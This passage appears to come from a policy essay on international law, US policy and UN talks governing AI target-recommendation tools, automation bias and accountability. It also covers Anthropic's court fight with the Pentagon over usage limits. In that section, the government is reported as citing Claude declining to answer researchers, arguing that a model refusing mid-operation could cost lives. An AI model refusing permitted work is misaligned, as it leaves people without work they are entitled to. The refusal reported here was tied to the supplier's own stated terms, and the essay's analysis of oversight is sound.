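The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 allows armed forces to attack only combatants and military objectives, a rule known as the principle of distinction. A reviewer therefore has to decide whether a person or building is a lawful target, not just whether it resembles one. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but the treaty sets no threshold for how much doubt is too much. A listing alone clearly isn't enough if only 31 per cent of the people on the list are true targets, as in the earlier invented example, though this is more open to argument at 90 per cent.

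Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians. Its proportionality rule also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but it has no common unit for lives and military advantage, so a person has to judge what is excessive.

Article 57 comes closest to requiring a human check. It obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. The article doesn't mention software or prescribe a method. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that people may rely on automated tools for parts of these legal judgements, within limits. A reviewer may therefore use a second program to check the first. But a reviewer who approves a name without opening evidence that is one click away has hardly done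 everything feasible.

Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, so it matters who created the time pressure. Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't choose a fast, AI-enabled method and then use the lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. This argument is persuasive when nothing outside the army forces it to hurry. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute because they thought a missile was coming at them, whereas the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name was not under attack. The treaty's wording doesn't settle the harder case of an army that speeds up because its enemy has done so.

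Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one. An operator can't do that once the drone has lost its link, so the check before then matters more. Being unable to cancel doesn't by itself make target lock unlawful, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either.

The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Russia and Ukraine are parties. Distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions also bind states that haven't joined the Protocol, as customary law, meaning rules states follow in practice and accept as binding. The United States and Israel accept these principles, but not every detail of the Protocol.

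Article 36, whose reach is disputed, requires a legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Autonomous weapons clearly need a review, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether decision-support systems do. They note that the ICRC wants reviews of tools that are built into weapon platforms or influence how forces use weapons. Reviewers also need reliable test results. Human Rights Watch says armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, partly because engineers often can't explain how a system reached its output.

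### American policy

The best-known wording on human control is in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which says autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording doesn't require a person to approve every target. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and American officials have said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. A ship's defences may therefore fire automatically at incoming missiles, while an attack on a building may call for more human involvement.

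A program that only ranks targets is not a weapon, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, conclude that the directive doesn't cover it. They say officials wrongly presume that a tool leaves human judgement intact if it shapes a decision but doesn't carry it out, and so have given such programs little scrutiny.

They want the Pentagon to extend the directive. The Pentagon would have to name one accountable person in the chain of command for each attack that relies on AI-generated targets. Operators would have to review each suggested target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle, and the software would have to keep readable records of how it reached its results. Lawyers would review the tools as a "means or method of warfare", which would settle the Article 36 question for American forces. These proposals would close a gap, but an order to review carefully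 does little to help a reviewer who has 2.9 minutes per target. The Pentagon would also have to limit the number of suggestions or hire more reviewers.

A commander has the same legal duties whether a suggestion comes from Maven or an analyst. The usual argument against new rules for such tools is that existing law and procedure already apply, since the commander also follows the same rules of engagement and can consult the same lawyers, and that rules written for particular software would soon be out of date. But armies developed the existing procedures for staffs that produced fewer targets and could explain where each came from, and those procedures were in force when somebody approved the strike on the school in Minab.

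American policy is changing. The targeting doctrine was revised in April 2026, and in June the White House ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the defence act for 2026 also provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. That could produce better evidence about accuracy, but it wouldn't by itself require anyone to check a target.

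### Texts that mention automation bias

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dozens of states have endorsed. It covers military AI in general, so it includes analysis tools. It calls on states to train the people who use AI or approve its use to understand its limits and mitigate the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and the training it relies on to address this bias can't replace time and independent evidence.

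Human Rights Watch objects that texts of this kind describe "responsibility" so generally that they may obscure duties states already have. The European Union's AI Act is more specific and mentions automation bias in its rule on human oversight of high-risk systems, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

In June 2026, states and other groups discussed military AI more broadly at the UN in Geneva, in informal exchanges that were not treaty negotiations. In a briefing for these exchanges, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states ensured, among other things, that the speed and scale of the work stayed within what users can mentally handle. A moratorium would address decision support more directly than anything in the weapons talks. But it would also stop uses that might protect civilians,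 and its effect would depend on what counts as the "basis" of a decision, because an army could easily claim that its software only supplied information.

### The UN expert group and its definition

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The last phrase meant the result could be a treaty or something weaker.

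The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target and the area, duration and number of attacks, and ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in time or that it can disable itself. They should also provide understandable interfaces and prevent or mitigate automation bias "as much as possible".

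The draft would have covered some of the drones in Ukraine. It counted a weapon as autonomous even if a person had set the target's parameters in advance, so a drone sent to look for any tank in a district would qualify. A drone with target lock probably wouldn't, because the operator selects the particular vehicle. The draft did not include software that only suggests targets to a person.

The experts adopted a revised text in early September 2026. It affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version removes references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability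 and traceability. Of these, explainability and traceability matter most for a human check, because a reviewer can't easily question a result without knowing where it came from.

Even so, the new definition may cover some analysis tools. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The lawyer Aurel Sari illustrates the difference in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) with a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without that data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon under the old wording. The new wording is looser, though the group's chair said it meant the same thing.

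Sari argues that a literal reading of the definition could cover sensors and analytical software simply because they can feed information into a targeting cycle that includes an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review them under Article 36. He says it is unclear whether the experts intended this. On his reading, a program that sends coordinates to a drone that attacks by itself could be part of an autonomous weapon. The same program would probably fall outside the definition if it sent them only to an artillery officer for approval, so the definition would miss the most common use of these tools.

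### What the review conference decided

The convention's review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years. They are to develop an instrument by 2028 and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a weaker verb. That verb is "develop" in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* and "elaborate" in other reports.

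Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that about 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

Reports give quite different figures for the majority in favour of negotiations. In September, 76 states supported starting them, and 70 of those were parties to the convention, or about 55 per cent of its members. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument. Voting for a resolution commits a government to less than saying it is ready to negotiate from a particular text, so fewer than 163 would probably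 accept strict limits.

Supporters of binding rules argue that the weapons are already reaching the battlefield and that voluntary standards won't restrain the countries building them. The United States and Russia have long maintained that existing law is sufficient. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) accuse them of blocking stronger language, and the article says that leading developers of such weapons want a freer hand. Countries could both believe the law is sufficient and want that freedom. Opponents can also fairly point out that a treaty doesn't bind countries that don't join it. Supporters could take the talks to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations, but none of the main military powers might join the resulting treaty.

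### Do analysis tools need a separate process?

Blanchard and Bruun say governments could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for it, or address it only as part of military AI in general.

Adding decision support to the weapons talks would build on more than a decade of work on human control. But those talks have mostly avoided distinguishing between technologies, so they might not cover problems specific to AI, such as poor training data. Decision support also covers far more than targeting. If the talks included all of it, they could become too broad to settle anything, and if they included only the tools closest to weapons, they would leave out much of the targeting cycle. A separate process could also cover data collection, surveillance and human rights law, but it would take time and money to set up and might produce conflicting rules for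 equipment that fits both categories. The third choice is the most flexible, but would probably produce only general principles.

Blanchard and Bruun don't choose between these options but recommend that states consider a dedicated process. The November outcome strengthens the case for one. The weapons talks have struggled for years with a much narrower subject, and adding target lists would give reluctant governments another reason to delay. But a separate process would face the same governments, which have less reason to accept limits on tools they already use every day. A first agreement might cover only records of when software was used and reviews of the tools before armies field them.

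### Limits in suppliers' contracts

A supplier can also restrict what an army does with its product. The main test so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* says the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The dispute alone doesn't show that the Pentagon had a specific project of either kind, because it could have rejected the ban without planning to do what the ban forbids.

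On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company sued in two courts. It argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI policy, had found no malicious conduct and had less drastic options. The government argued that a model's refusal to cooperate during an operation could lead to deaths. As evidence, it cited one agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers, and a possible operation that Anthropic believed would have breached Claude's terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

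Anthropic won the first case. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, permanently blocked the supply chain risk designation. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it could not tell contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

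On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, because the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case refers to "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority therefore did not require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge would have. The government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

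By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the second ruling. The California injunction still stood, but the Pentagon could use the surviving designation to have Claude removed from its contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement. It also notes that the government might use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

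The Pentagon argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight a war, and Anthropic argues that a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous. Both arguments are good, but even a complete victory for Anthropic would do little to ensure that people check targets. Its restriction on weapons applied to strikes without a person in control, whereas in the Iran campaign Claude was already ranking targets for people to approve. The Pentagon can also turn to a supplier with fewer objections.

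### Who answers for a wrong approval?

Software can't bear legal responsibility, so a state or a person has to answer for a wrong strike. The state's responsibility is simpler. A state answers for what its armed forces do, and under the Protocol it may owe compensation if they break the rules, whichever program suggested the target.

Holding an individual criminally responsible is much harder. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, and an analyst who honestly believed the software had found a militant did not intend to attack a civilian. Some courts have accepted recklessness, which might cover someone who ignored an obvious warning. But the more an analyst trusted the software, the easier it is to believe that the mistake was honest, so automation bias that leads to a death can also support the analyst's defense.

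A commander who orders cursory checks may bear more responsibility. If he knows that about 10 per cent of a list is wrong and approves 1,000 strikes from it without further verification, he should expect about 100 mistakes, even if he can't tell which strikes they will be. If his staff had time to check, he has probably breached the duty to verify. But that breach isn't automatically a war crime, and his own army may be the only body able to punish him.

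Blanchard and Bruun describe two further obstacles raised in debates about autonomous weapons, and similar ones arise with decision support. People may be unable to explain why a complex system produced a result, and many people contributed to it. If one person labelled the training pictures, another set the threshold, a third failed to update a database, and an analyst clicked "accept", each can blame the others.

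Naming one accountable person for each attack, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, would prevent this. But an army might name the analyst at the end of the process, who had the least control over the software, the staffing and the pace. It would be fairer to hold the analyst responsible for ignoring evidence on the screen, and the commander responsible for giving the analyst the time and evidence to check.

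Investigators would need records to tell these failures apart. The December 2025 draft said that states must have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents with autonomous weapons, but it did not extend this requirement to analysis tools. After the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, Central Command could not determine whether AI had helped to choose the target.
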